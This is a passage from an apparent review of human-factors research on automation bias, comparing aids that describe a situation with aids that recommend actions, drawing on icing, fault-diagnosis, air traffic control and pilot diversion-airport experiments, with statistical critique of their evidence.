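Layton, Smith and colleagues object to explaining these results as overreliance on the computer. If the only evidence of overreliance is that a pilot accepted a poor route, overreliance cannot also be the reason he accepted it. The word describes the outcome but does not explain what he noticed, what he compared or why the poor route looked better. They prefer accounts of how a particular display affects a person's thinking, like the one they gave for Case 1.

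Their objection to "overreliance" as a cause is a good one, but it applies less to "complacency" when researchers measure checking separately from the final choice. Complacency is then more than another name for the error, because the measure can fail to explain it. Manzey and colleagues defined complacency by the share of necessary readings a student opened, and found that it accounted for only seven of the 18 wrong acceptances.

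Keeping "overreliance" as the name of an outcome is also useful in practice. An airline needs to know how often its crews accept bad advice before it can decide whether the problem is worth fixing, and it can count those acceptances without knowing their causes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the terms this way. It treats automation bias as a hazard that organisations must reduce, whose reported harms range from false legal accusations to deaths. Detailed accounts of single displays would be hard to combine across such different settings.

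Naming the errors may help people avoid them. In another of Skitka's experiments, students told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong ones. Students told that they must verify followed an average of 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, which also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59, reliably fewer than either of the others. That training included practical advice as well as the names, so the names may not have caused the improvement, and the training did not reduce omission errors.

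## Aids that describe the situation compared with aids that recommend an action

An aid for a pilot in icing conditions can just show where the ice is forming, or it can also recommend what to do about it. If a recommendation makes people deliberate less, those who get only the description should examine more of the evidence themselves and follow the aid less often when it is wrong.

Several experiments have compared the two kinds of aid. Some recorded what people looked at or how long they took, which measures deliberation fairly directly. Others counted right and wrong decisions, but one cannot tell from an error alone whether a person skipped the evidence or studied it and misjudged it.

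### Icing and command decisions

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had airline pilots deal with ice in a full flight simulator. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, one aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane and left the response to the pilot. A second aid also recommended a response. For comparison, pilots dealt with icing without any aid.

Both kinds of aid considerably increased the number of correct decisions when they were accurate. When the aids were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Their performance fell further with the aid that recommended a response.

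A pilot who believed a wrong status display would presumably have chosen the wrong response too. The additional loss with the recommendation therefore suggests that working out a response gave some pilots another chance to notice that the ice was somewhere else. This is an inference from their errors, because the results cover the pilots' decisions but not what they examined beforehand.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern with students in a simulated command-and-control task. One aid gave only information, and the others supported the decision itself at three levels. Every aid improved performance when its advice was accurate. When the advice was inaccurate, people decided less accurately than they did with no aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a single best choice. Rovira and colleagues also examined decision speed, but people can decide faster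 without checking less.

### Three aids for finding faults

Manzey and colleagues logged which readings students opened in a simulated life-support task, so they could see directly when students skipped evidence. Three groups of 14 students had an aid, and a fourth group had none. The first group's aid only diagnosed the fault. The second group's aid also listed the steps to take, and the third group's would carry out those steps once the student confirmed them.

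The aids were available in the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. They diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. While the aids were working properly, students who had one diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for students without one.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended steps | Diagnosis, steps and automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to the correct repair order | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
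| Average time oxygen was out of range during faults | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Adding recommended steps to the diagnosis made almost no difference. The two groups took the same time and opened similar shares of the readings needed to check the diagnosis. However, with 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed even a 30-percentage-point difference in how many accepted the wrong diagnosis.

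The task itself also gives a reason to expect little difference. A student who accepts that a particular valve is blocked has to order the repair for a blocked valve, so the diagnosis practically determines the main decision. A weather forecast determines much less, because a pilot who accepts the forecast can still fly north or south of the storm. An aid that describes the situation leaves people something to deliberate about only if several actions remain reasonable given the description. The four-stage model classifies both the diagnosis and the forecast as information analysis.

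Users of the aid that carried out the repair sent the correct order seven to eight seconds sooner than the other two groups, although all three groups received the same diagnoses. They also spent significantly less time checking than the group with only a diagnosis. For the hardest faults, they usually opened the necessary readings but skipped the test actions that would have distinguished two possible causes. Manzey and colleagues connect this with these students never having to operate the controls after ordering a repair. The interface may also have saved some of the time, since confirming a plan probably took fewer clicks than choosing a repair from a menu.

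This group nevertheless accepted the wrong diagnosis slightly less often than the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

In an earlier experiment with essentially the same task, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) tested an aid that carried out its plan unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. People using this aid, the most automated in the experiment, spent longer cross-checking the diagnosis than people whose aid only recommended actions. Manzey and colleagues caution that the fixed waiting time and strong practice effects make this result hard to interpret. People may have taken longer because a quick decision would not have started the repair any sooner. On the ten-level scale, acting after approval and acting unless vetoed are neighbouring levels, but they may affect checking in opposite ways.

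Whether students had seen the aid fail made a clearer difference than the kind of aid. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, all 88 students used the aid that carried out repairs. Nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail during the session accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail at the start. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. Experiments that compare kinds of aid therefore have to give every group the same experience of failure. Otherwise, researchers may attribute the effect of that experience to the aid's design.

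### The same information with and without a recommendation

An aid that recommends an action often also explains its recommendation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the added information. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, varied the two independently. They asked 142 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, 60 with a recommendation and 60 without. The students had up to a minute for each choice.

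Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores were better. The weight of each score changed from mission to mission. For example, travel time and discoverability might count for 45% each and fuel for 10%. Traffic and other conditions along a vehicle's path changed its scores, so the student had to work out which conditions applied and adjust the scores.

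One group did all this using the map and a list of alerts. A second group also saw bar charts of the adjusted scores, and a third saw the arithmetic used to produce each bar. The computer sometimes left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, so some of the charts were wrong.

After choosing a vehicle, the students with charts had to judge whether the computer's information had been accurate. This judgment measures how closely they had examined the information, though less directly than a log of which readings they opened would. It is more informative than the choice of vehicle alone, because a student could pick the right vehicle without noticing that a chart was wrong.

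Students chose faster and more accurately when they had a recommendation, but they were worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate. More information made decisions faster and lowered workload, but it significantly improved choices only when students also had a recommendation.

In this experiment, people who received a recommendation examined the information less closely but made better choices. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may expect to gain more from processing information when they have no recommendation to use, which fits the effort-saving explanation. Removing the recommendation would have made these students think harder but decide less well. It would presumably do less harm if recommendations were wrong more often. The students also learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly, which may have helped them judge how far to trust the computer, whereas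 a dispatcher rarely finds out how a rejected route would have turned out.

It is uncertain how far findings about one kind of aid apply to the other. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists four influences on how much people depend on an aid: its reliability, its transparency, the difficulty of the problem, and whether it only diagnoses the situation or also recommends an action. Most of the earlier research on the first three used aids that only diagnosed.

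### When the computer does the noticing

An aid can change how people plan even if it never recommends an action. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues studied eight retired air traffic controllers with an average of about 25 years' experience. In one condition, the controllers watched the traffic in their sector, looked for conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together) and resolved them. In the other, the screen hid all the traffic until the computer detected a conflict. The screen then showed every aircraft and highlighted the two involved, but the controller still had to decide what to do.

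Controllers issued a resolution within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they had found the conflict themselves, and in 49% when the computer had found it. In heavier traffic the figures were 64% and 51%. Mercer and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, although each comparison they made showed a difference in the same direction.

Controllers who did their own detection had been following the traffic before the clock started and may already have done some of the planning, so their faster responses don't mean that they thought less. They also started the clock themselves by pressing a key to report a conflict, and a controller who forgot to press it immediately would appear to respond faster. In the other condition, the traffic reappeared with overlapping labels that the controller might have to untangle before responding.

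The screen recordings are better evidence about planning. They showed that controllers sometimes delayed a resolution to fit it into a larger plan for the sector. But when the computer detected the conflicts, controllers mostly resolved each one soon after it appeared, a pattern that Mercer and colleagues call "see and fix". Many crews in the Boeing 727 simulator similarly patched their flight plans one problem at a time. However, hiding all the traffic was an extreme form of help, and the researchers never intended it for a working system.

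Highlighting can also affect what people notice when the rest of the traffic stays on the screen. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task. Some had automation that highlighted conflicts and near misses, some had automation that resolved conflicts by itself, and some had both. The automation failed once.

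When the highlighting still worked, people who had both highlighting and resolving automation noticed a failed resolution 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolving automation, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But when both aids failed, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with the resolving automation alone. Among people who had only the highlighting, it was 42 points higher.

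About half or more of the people with only highlighting missed the conflict when the highlighting failed. Their miss rate was 42 points higher than the rate with the resolving automation alone, which must have been at least 8% because another group's rate was 8 points lower.

Bowden and colleagues think people relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. They infer this from misses and detection times, not from a record of where people looked, but it fits how such displays work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a similar display in which a highlighted pair is not necessarily in conflict, and the person has to judge how far apart the aircraft will pass. The person therefore still evaluates the highlighted pairs, but may never consider a pair that the computer does not highlight.

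### Listing several possibilities

An aid can also describe a situation by listing what might happen next. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder evaluated a military planning aid, also called Weasel, that generates possible enemy courses of action. An analyst enters assumptions about the terrain, the enemy's units and the rules the enemy is likely to follow. Weasel then generates every arrangement of units that fits those assumptions, and the analyst can edit the results or change an assumption and try again.

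An aid that generates a list of the enemy's options is hard to classify as either describing the situation or recommending an action, because an analyst who accepts the list has not yet accepted a plan for his own side.

The 18 participants came from the US Army and Air Force. Five were experts with at least six years' experience, and the other 13 had less. They worked on three scenarios, and two evaluators scored their sets of enemy plans from 1 to 10. Using Weasel improved the scores overall (p = 0.018). The gain was clear among the less experienced participants (p = 0.0002) but not among the experts (p = 0.25). Without Weasel, the experts scored significantly higher than the others.

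In the third scenario, Weasel's list left out plans in which the enemy defended every approach. The evaluators gave the list a very poor score, but the participants who had seen it did no worse on average than people working by hand. Some of them did repeat the omission, though Hayes and colleagues give the number as three in one place and five in another, and say that three of the five were experts. Only one person made the same omission when working by hand.

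Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation, like the computer's eastern route in the flight-planning experiment. This is plausible because an analyst can add a missing plan without rejecting the rest of the list. However, the two experiments used different tasks and scored the results differently, so comparing them provides only weak evidence.

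The experiment also varied whether people saw the computer's list before or after making their own. Four of the five who repeated the omission had made their own list first. Two of the three procedures had people start that way, so this is about what one would expect if the order didn't matter.

But one of those two procedures made people choose between their entire list and Weasel's, so anyone who preferred Weasel's list had to accept its omission too. The other procedure let people revise their own list after seeing Weasel's. It would be a fairer test of whether thinking first helps, but Hayes and colleagues give no separate count for it. They scored the finished lists, so their results measure the quality of people's answers more directly than their deliberation.

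### What the pooled results show

Experiments of this kind are often small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning later examined critically. The experiments covered tasks as different as icing decisions and fault diagnosis, so averaging the raw scores would have made no sense.

Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They also ranked the conditions by their results, treating two as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

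In Manzey and colleagues' study, for example, the students with no aid had the worst routine performance, the groups with the two less automated aids tied, and the group with automatic repair did best. These four groups make six pairs. The more automated group did better in five pairs, and the other pair tied. Kendall's formula adjusts for the tie by dividing 5 by √(6 × 5), which gives 0.91.

Across the experiments, the average correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51. The correlation was −0.34 for performance after the automation failed completely and people had to do the task manually, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload tended to fall as automation increased, but this pattern was weaker. Researchers call the trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that losses were most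 likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

Designers could use that boundary as a convenient rule, letting the computer describe the situation and leaving the choice of action to the person. The icing and command-and-control results support this rule. In the fault-finding experiment, however, moving from description to recommendation made no visible difference to how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis. In Bowden and colleagues' later experiment, people missed far more when an aid that only described the situation failed.

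The ranking method can also make the effect of having any aid look like an effect of more automation. The meta-analysis gives Manzey and colleagues' experiment a tau of −0.71 for situation awareness. The formula gives the same value if the unaided group did better than all three aided groups and the aided groups tied, since −3 divided by √(6 × 3) is −0.71 (a new calculation). The figure probably reflects the wrong diagnoses that students accepted, because the meta-analysis counts such errors as indirect signs of poor situation awareness. If so, it shows that the aids misled people, but not that aids that recommended an action misled them more than aids that only diagnosed the problem.

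The losses after a breakdown are even weaker evidence about deliberation. In the last block of the fault-finding experiment, everyone worked manually again. Students who had used the automatic repair were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range than in the first block, while users of the other two aids improved. All three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster. The students with automatic repair had missed practice at operating the controls but not at diagnosing faults.

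Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, as Manzey and colleagues report it, supports the same conclusion. People in that simulated control task had trouble returning to manual work mainly when the automation had been carrying out actions (the taxonomy's "implementing" function), rather than generating or selecting options.

An earlier experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) comes closer to measuring deliberation because it used a planning task and recorded decision time. After working with a decision aid, people took longer to decide without it. The increase was greatest for those who had used an expert system that needed their consent before acting. The slowdown more likely came from losing practice or losing track of the situation than from thinking more carefully.

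### Professionals in realistic settings

Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work, because only four of its 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise, and Cummings and Mitchell (2007) gave military personnel futuristic scenarios in a laboratory simulator. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder studied airline pilots.

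Jamieson and Skraaning also report an early result from their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators used four levels of automated procedures in a full-scale simulator. The table shows their tau values for three of the measures, with a dash where they list none.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after returning to manual work | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
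| Calhoun and colleagues | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 1 | – | – |
| Skraaning and Jamieson | 0 | – | 1 |

Only the icing experiment shows the expected gain in routine performance, and no experiment shows the expected loss of situation awareness. In the nuclear simulator, situation awareness improved as automation increased. The effect was large, with the level of automation accounting for 30% of the variation left after removing other known sources (partial eta squared = 0.30). Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that little evidence supports predicting the effects of automation on complex work from its level, although they accept that such predictions may hold for simple tasks.

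The table is good evidence against assuming that the laboratory pattern applies everywhere, but much weaker evidence that the trade-off is absent from professional work. Only one of the five experiments has a value for performance after returning to manual work, so the other four cannot show whether people did worse after the return. A tau of 0 can also come from a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect, because the method treats non-significant differences as ties. This problem is particularly likely in experiments with professionals, since controllers and nuclear operators are hard to recruit in large numbers.

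The icing experiment is a more serious difficulty for Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion. Their table lists only the experiment's gain in routine performance, but Manzey and colleagues report that its pilots, in a realistic simulator, made worse decisions when the aids were inaccurate, and that the loss was greater with aids that recommended an action. That result probably doesn't fit the table's column for returning to manual work, because the aid gave wrong advice instead of breaking down, but wrong advice is the more relevant kind of failure for a decision aid.

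Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, defended a refined version of the trade-off model in his reply to Kaber. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that refinement will help. They cite Price, who warned in 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines would need large amounts of performance data "calibrated to the specific conditions of a new design", and that such data would probably never exist.

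The two positions are partly compatible. A designer can take a pooled trend as a warning that people may do worse when a more automated aid fails, even if the trend can't predict how a particular crew will respond to a particular display. To find that out, the designer would have to test the display with its intended users, include cases where its advice is wrong, and record what the users examine before they decide.

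## Route and diversion aids for pilots and dispatchers since the 1990s

When a flight can't reach its planned destination, the pilots have to divert to another airport, and a poor choice of airport can be dangerous. *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover. The landing gear did not fully retract after take-off, which made the aircraft burn extra fuel. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

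Pilots planning a diversion have far fewer options than pilots planning a way around a storm. Usually only a few airports are within reach, and a computer can list them with the flying time, fuel and weather for each. The designer must decide whether the computer should rank the airports, mark problems with them, or only list them.

### Interviews with pilots

In the 2023 study, researchers built two mock-ups of a diversion aid and discussed them with professional pilots, using the example of a passenger having a heart attack. In one mock-up, the pilot set criteria, such as landing within 40 minutes with a crosswind below 15 knots, and put them in order of importance. The computer proposed suitable criteria for the emergency, then ranked the airports and marked the best ones. The other mock-up only drew attention to data the pilot ought to know.

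The pilots said they would not trust such an aid blindly, but they also didn't want to stop during an emergency to work out whether to trust it. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) attribute this to the extra work of reviewing a finished recommendation. That task is separate from the pilots' own reasoning and gets harder as the decision gets more complex.

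The interviews also showed that pilots prepare for diversions before anything goes wrong. In normal flight they keep track of surrounding airports and have a backup plan ready. An aid that appears only in an emergency does not support this preparation.

Pilots' comments on mock-ups can show what they would like, but are weak evidence of how an aid would change their decisions. The team tested this effect in its next study.

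### Four versions of one aid

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) ran different versions of a diversion aid on a tablet beside an Airbus A320 simulator. Every version had a map and a table of surrounding airports, with the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. They differed in what the computer added and when the pilot could see it.

| Version | Before the emergency | After the emergency |
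|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Table sorted by flying time |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Table sorted by the computer's score, with up to three airports recommended and problems in yellow or red |
| Hints | Table with general problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red | Table sorted by flying time, with the colours adjusted to the emergency |
| Combined | Same as the hints version | Same as the recommendations version |

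The researchers call the hints "continuous support". For example, a 16-knot crosswind might be shown without colour in normal flight but in colour after an engine failure.

The computer recommended airports by scoring each one on every criterion, weighting the scores and adding them up. An airport lost more points for falling short of a criterion than it gained for exceeding it. Pilots could edit the criteria and see the ranking change. The formula was tuned by hand and involved no machine learning, but it had so many criteria that a pilot could hardly trace why one airport ranked above another.

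The plain version is already at about level 2 on the ten-level scale, because it lists the alternatives. The recommendations version is at level 3, because it narrows them to a few. The hints leave the full list in place and automate more of the information analysis. Pilots today have to collect this information from several places, so even the plain version gives them a good deal of help. The experiment therefore compares different ways of adding to that help.

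The hints version also combined two changes, colouring the problems and letting pilots study the table before the emergency. A fifth version with the plain table available in normal flight would have separated their effects.

### Three emergencies

The 32 pilots came from four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flight hours. All but two were first officers. Eight pilots used each version, and all 32 flew the same three scenarios in the same order while thinking aloud. The researchers told them that the computer used only the information shown in the table.

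The opening scenario was meant to build trust. An engine failed as the aircraft climbed out of Geneva for London. The computer recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it.

In the next scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the computer recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected resistance because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred to stay in Europe. Yet 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain version, so the recommendation evidently made no difference to the outcome. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

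The researchers designed the last scenario so that the computer would recommend a poor choice. A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the computer recommended Hanover, the usual alternate. It did not consider traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which had filled up in the real incident behind the scenario. The researchers made Hanover more attractive by giving Berlin and other airports slightly worse, though still workable, weather. Pilots who asked what the airline wanted were told that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

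If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was running out of capacity, so anyone who chose Hanover had not mentioned traffic. The table gives the number of pilots out of eight.

| Hamburg closure | Plain | Recommendations | Hints | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
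| Considered the first few airports in the table | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Considered options of their own | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

### How strong is the evidence of overreliance?

Six of the eight pilots given recommendations chose Hanover, the trap, compared with one of the eight given the plain table. Zhang and colleagues report p = 0.02 on a one-sided Fisher test, and a two-sided test gives 0.04. This is fairly good evidence that recommendations on their own led more pilots to choose Hanover than the plain table did. The one-sided p-values were 0.14 for hints alone and 0.28 for the combined version.

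The evidence that hints are safer than recommendations is much weaker. Zhang and Reicherts write that hints led to less overreliance, but the counts are four of eight with hints and six of eight with recommendations, and a two-sided test gives a p of about 0.61 (this and the remaining figures in this part are new calculations). Adding the early table to the recommendations reduced the count from six to three, with a p of about 0.31.

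The experiment can also be treated as a test of two features, each present for half of the pilots. Nine of the 16 pilots who saw recommendations chose Hanover, compared with five of the 16 who didn't (p ≈ 0.29). Seven of the 16 who had the early table with hints chose Hanover, as did seven of the 16 who didn't have it. The early table may help pilots who also get recommendations and harm those who don't, or the pattern may be noise.

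Choosing Hanover is also an imperfect measure of whether pilots thought about traffic. Two pilots in the plain group avoided Hanover without mentioning traffic, because Berlin was closer. Counting only the pilots who mentioned traffic shrinks the plain group's lead over the recommendations group to five against two (p ≈ 0.31). Across all four groups, seven of the 16 pilots with recommendations mentioned traffic, as did eight of the 16 without.

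So the recommendations may have mattered most for pilots who never thought of traffic. All nine of these pilots who saw a recommendation went to Hanover. Of the eight who saw no recommendation, five went to Hanover and three to Berlin. If so, the recommendation did little to stop pilots from thinking of traffic, the missing factor, but it made the consequences worse for those who overlooked it. The numbers are too small to be sure.

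Calling all 14 Hanover choices overreliance is also hard to justify, since the plain and hints versions never recommended Hanover. The hints may still have steered pilots towards it by showing Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they judged the runway perfectly usable, while pilots with the plain version mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. An aid that only describes the situation can therefore still influence the choice if it shows a harmless fact in a warning colour.

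### Do recommendations make people reason backwards?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a recommendation makes people start from an answer and look for reasons to keep or reject it. They call this backward reasoning. In forward reasoning, a pilot starts from the situation and works towards an option.

The results for the engine failure fit their account quite well. All eight pilots with recommendations started from the recommended airports. With hints alone, only three started from the top of the table, and six considered options they had found another way. (Pilots could do both, so the counts can total more than eight.) But five of the eight pilots with the plain version also started from the top of the table, where the computer had put the nearest airports, so some pilots who seemed to defer to a recommendation may just have been reading the table from the top.

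The heart attack scenario provides the best evidence that preparation changes how pilots use a recommendation. Six pilots in the combined group treated the recommendation of Casablanca as confirmation of a choice they already had in mind, compared with two in the recommendations group. Pilots who saw the recommendation without preparation more often treated it as an option to check.

But some pilots using the plain version, which recommended no airport, also checked just one when they had no time to lose. They looked at the first airport in the table and asked whether anything ruled it out. This may be normal expert behaviour. According to the recognition-primed decision model, which Zhang and colleagues summarize in their 2023 article, experts often think of one suitable option, test it in their heads, and look for another only if it fails. A pilot testing a recommended airport does much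 the same, but the recommendation came from a formula, which may have left out something the pilot would have considered when choosing an airport.

In the Hamburg closure, all eight pilots who received recommendations considered options of their own, and most still chose Hanover. This resembles the flight-planning experiment, where pilots drew a better route and then accepted the computer's. However, "options of their own" is a loose category that includes sorting the table by another column and asking the airline for its preferences, which included Hanover.

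Zhang and colleagues point to three pilots in the recommendations group who ignored the recommendations in this scenario. Two of them thought of traffic, while none of the other five did. The researchers conclude that forward reasoning helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system. It may have, but those pilots chose to ignore the recommendations, and pilots careful enough to do so may also be more likely to think of traffic. In the combined group, at least three pilots considered the recommendations and also thought of traffic, so starting with the computer's list did not prevent pilots from thinking of it.

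The researchers' explanation for the combined version also does not easily fit the results from the Hamburg closure. This was the only scenario in which the combined group did better than the recommendations group at avoiding a poor choice. Yet the researchers say that preparing in normal flight was of little use there, because pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. Something else, such as greater familiarity with the display, may have helped, but chance is also a reasonable explanation.

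The experiment supports the claim that pilots who have already formed a view can use a recommendation to check it, while pilots who haven't are more likely to start from the recommendation. This is narrower than the claim about backward reasoning in general. It remains uncertain whether starting from the recommendation makes pilots miss things.

### Decision time

After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain version (p = 0.066), pilots with hints 99 seconds sooner (p = 0.025), and pilots with both 119 seconds sooner (p = 0.006). The three versions with added help did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers had expected recommendations to produce faster decisions than hints but also more overreliance, and they did not find this pattern.

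In the heart-attack scenario, the combined group was 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues call this difference significant, but p was 0.073, and they used a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05. In the Hamburg closure scenario, where nobody was in a hurry, the versions made no detectable difference.

Zhang and colleagues think that reviewing a recommendation took up the time that the recommendation saved. This is plausible and fits what the pilots had said in 2023. But timing started when the pilot opened the aid or switched it to emergency mode, and by then pilots with the hints or combined version could already have spent a couple of minutes with the table. Some of their deliberation was therefore not timed, as with the air traffic controllers who detected their own conflicts. A shorter time is still useful in an emergency, when pilots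 have more urgent things to do.

### What the pilots liked

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the aid was most useful for its quick overview of so much information, which even the plain version provided. Some airlines have pilots fill in a similar table by hand.

Seventeen pilots found the recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or saw no use for them. One pilot in the combined group described how easily a crew could go along with a recommendation: "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover." All the pilots accepted the hints, although seven stressed that the colours had to make sense. A pilot who had used the hints version said it felt like "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me."

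Only three pilots wondered why the computer had recommended a particular airport, while seventeen wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve. The second kind of question can reveal a gap in the computer's model. One pilot suggested adding a blank column to the table for factors the system had left out, where traffic could have been listed.

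Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested pilots alone, although airliners normally have two. A second pilot might have raised the traffic problem or accepted what the screen showed. The pilots also lacked some of their usual maps and performance calculators.

### How this differs from the flight-planning work

Zhang and colleagues name the 1997 article by Smith and his co-authors as the study closest to their own. Its flight-planning testbed added automation step by step, so the pilots with the most automation also had the most tools. Zhang's 2024 versions combine two kinds of help in different ways, so researchers can compare the effects of a recommendation with and without earlier support.

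The 2024 design also comes closer to testing the 1997 article's claim that a suggestion influences people most when it comes early in their own evaluation. The recommendations group and the combined group saw the same recommendation after the same event, but only the combined group had been able to study the airports beforehand. The recommendations group made six poor choices and the combined group made three, a difference that is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance.

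However, the 2024 pilots picked a diversion airport from a table and never had to build a plan. The pilots who sketched routes came to doubt the forecast while choosing each leg. The 2024 experiment therefore cannot show whether building a plan makes people examine it more closely.

Smith has continued to work on the problem. In *Personal favorites from our work at OSU*, he lists two works with E. Baumann, from 2019 and 2020, on automation's unintended effects on its users. The 2019 work concerns degraded operations in NextGen, the programme to modernize US air traffic control.

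### A language model as adviser

Pilots can converse with newer diversion aids. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes one that uses a large language model along with current flight data, the weather and nearby airports. In a simulated flight with a suspected fuel leak, it gave the pilot a list of diversion options ranked by runway length, weather and distance. The pilot could also ask it questions, such as how long the fuel would last.

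The crews in the Boeing 727 simulator had complained that they could not question their adviser, so this is an improvement. It would help deliberation most if pilots used it to test their own plans. If they ask what is wrong with their preferred airport, the computer can look for something they missed, whereas asking how long the fuel will last only gets them a fact they need for any plan.

Three professional pilots tried the system in that scenario and in another involving a double hydraulic pump failure on approach to Seattle. All three praised its ability to evaluate nearby airports. Those who followed its instructions resolved the situation faster than those who did not. With only three pilots, that comparison is very weak evidence, and pilots who relied too much on the system would also follow wrong instructions quickly.

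### Route aids in airline use

Airlines mostly use route aids to save fuel and time on ordinary flights, where a poor suggestion usually does less harm than it would in an emergency. NASA's Traffic Aware Planner runs on a tablet in the cockpit. AVweb's *NASA Tests Flight Planning Software* reports that the planner can update its recommended routes as often as every 60 seconds, based on the weather, winds, traffic and the aircraft's fuel burn. The computer generates and evaluates the route, and the crew decides whether to pursue it.

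During an eight-month trial on three Alaska Airlines aircraft, five of the first six flights with the planner made route changes that saved time or fuel. In simulated flights, the average saving was about four minutes and 400 to 500 pounds of fuel. Unlike the Flight Plan Advisor in the 727 simulator, the planner looks for improvements continuously, even when nothing has gone wrong, so a crew could get a suggestion without having thought about the route at all. The reported savings don't show whether the crews compared the suggestions with anything besides their current plan.

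Flyways, made by Airspace Intelligence, helps dispatchers plan routes. The science journalist Karen Kwon describes in *Aerospace America* how Alaska Airlines' dispatchers, each with about 20 flights to plan, used to collect weather and airspace information from many websites. Flyways puts it on one screen. It also alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route, such as a slightly different path with better winds that would save seven minutes.

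The dispatcher may therefore have a route in mind before the suggestion arrives, unlike the pilots who used the automatic version of the flight-planning testbed. Flyways learns from dispatchers' past decisions and from weather and traffic data, but it can still widen the search because it often proposes routes that dispatchers might not have considered. It also displays all the airline's flights together, so a dispatcher can see when a colleague has planned another arrival at the same airport for the same time.

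In a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the system's suggestions. That rate doesn't show how carefully they considered each one. Suppose that 40 of every 100 suggestions are good. A dispatcher who studies them all might accept 32 good ones and no poor ones, while a dispatcher who accepts 32 at random would end up, on average, with about 13 good ones and 19 poor ones.

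To tell these dispatchers apart, the airline would need to know how good the suggestions were and what the dispatchers examined before answering. Flyways collects some of this information by prompting dispatchers for a reason when they dismiss a suggestion. Kwon mentions no similar prompt when they accept one. If there is none, accepting takes less effort than dismissing, and the airline learns more about its dispatchers' doubts than about why they agreed. The software learns from both kinds of answer, so careless acceptances could affect later suggestions.

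Alaska Airlines calculates that Flyways saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022. Kwon relies largely on executives at the airline and the software company, and quotes no dispatchers on how they decide.

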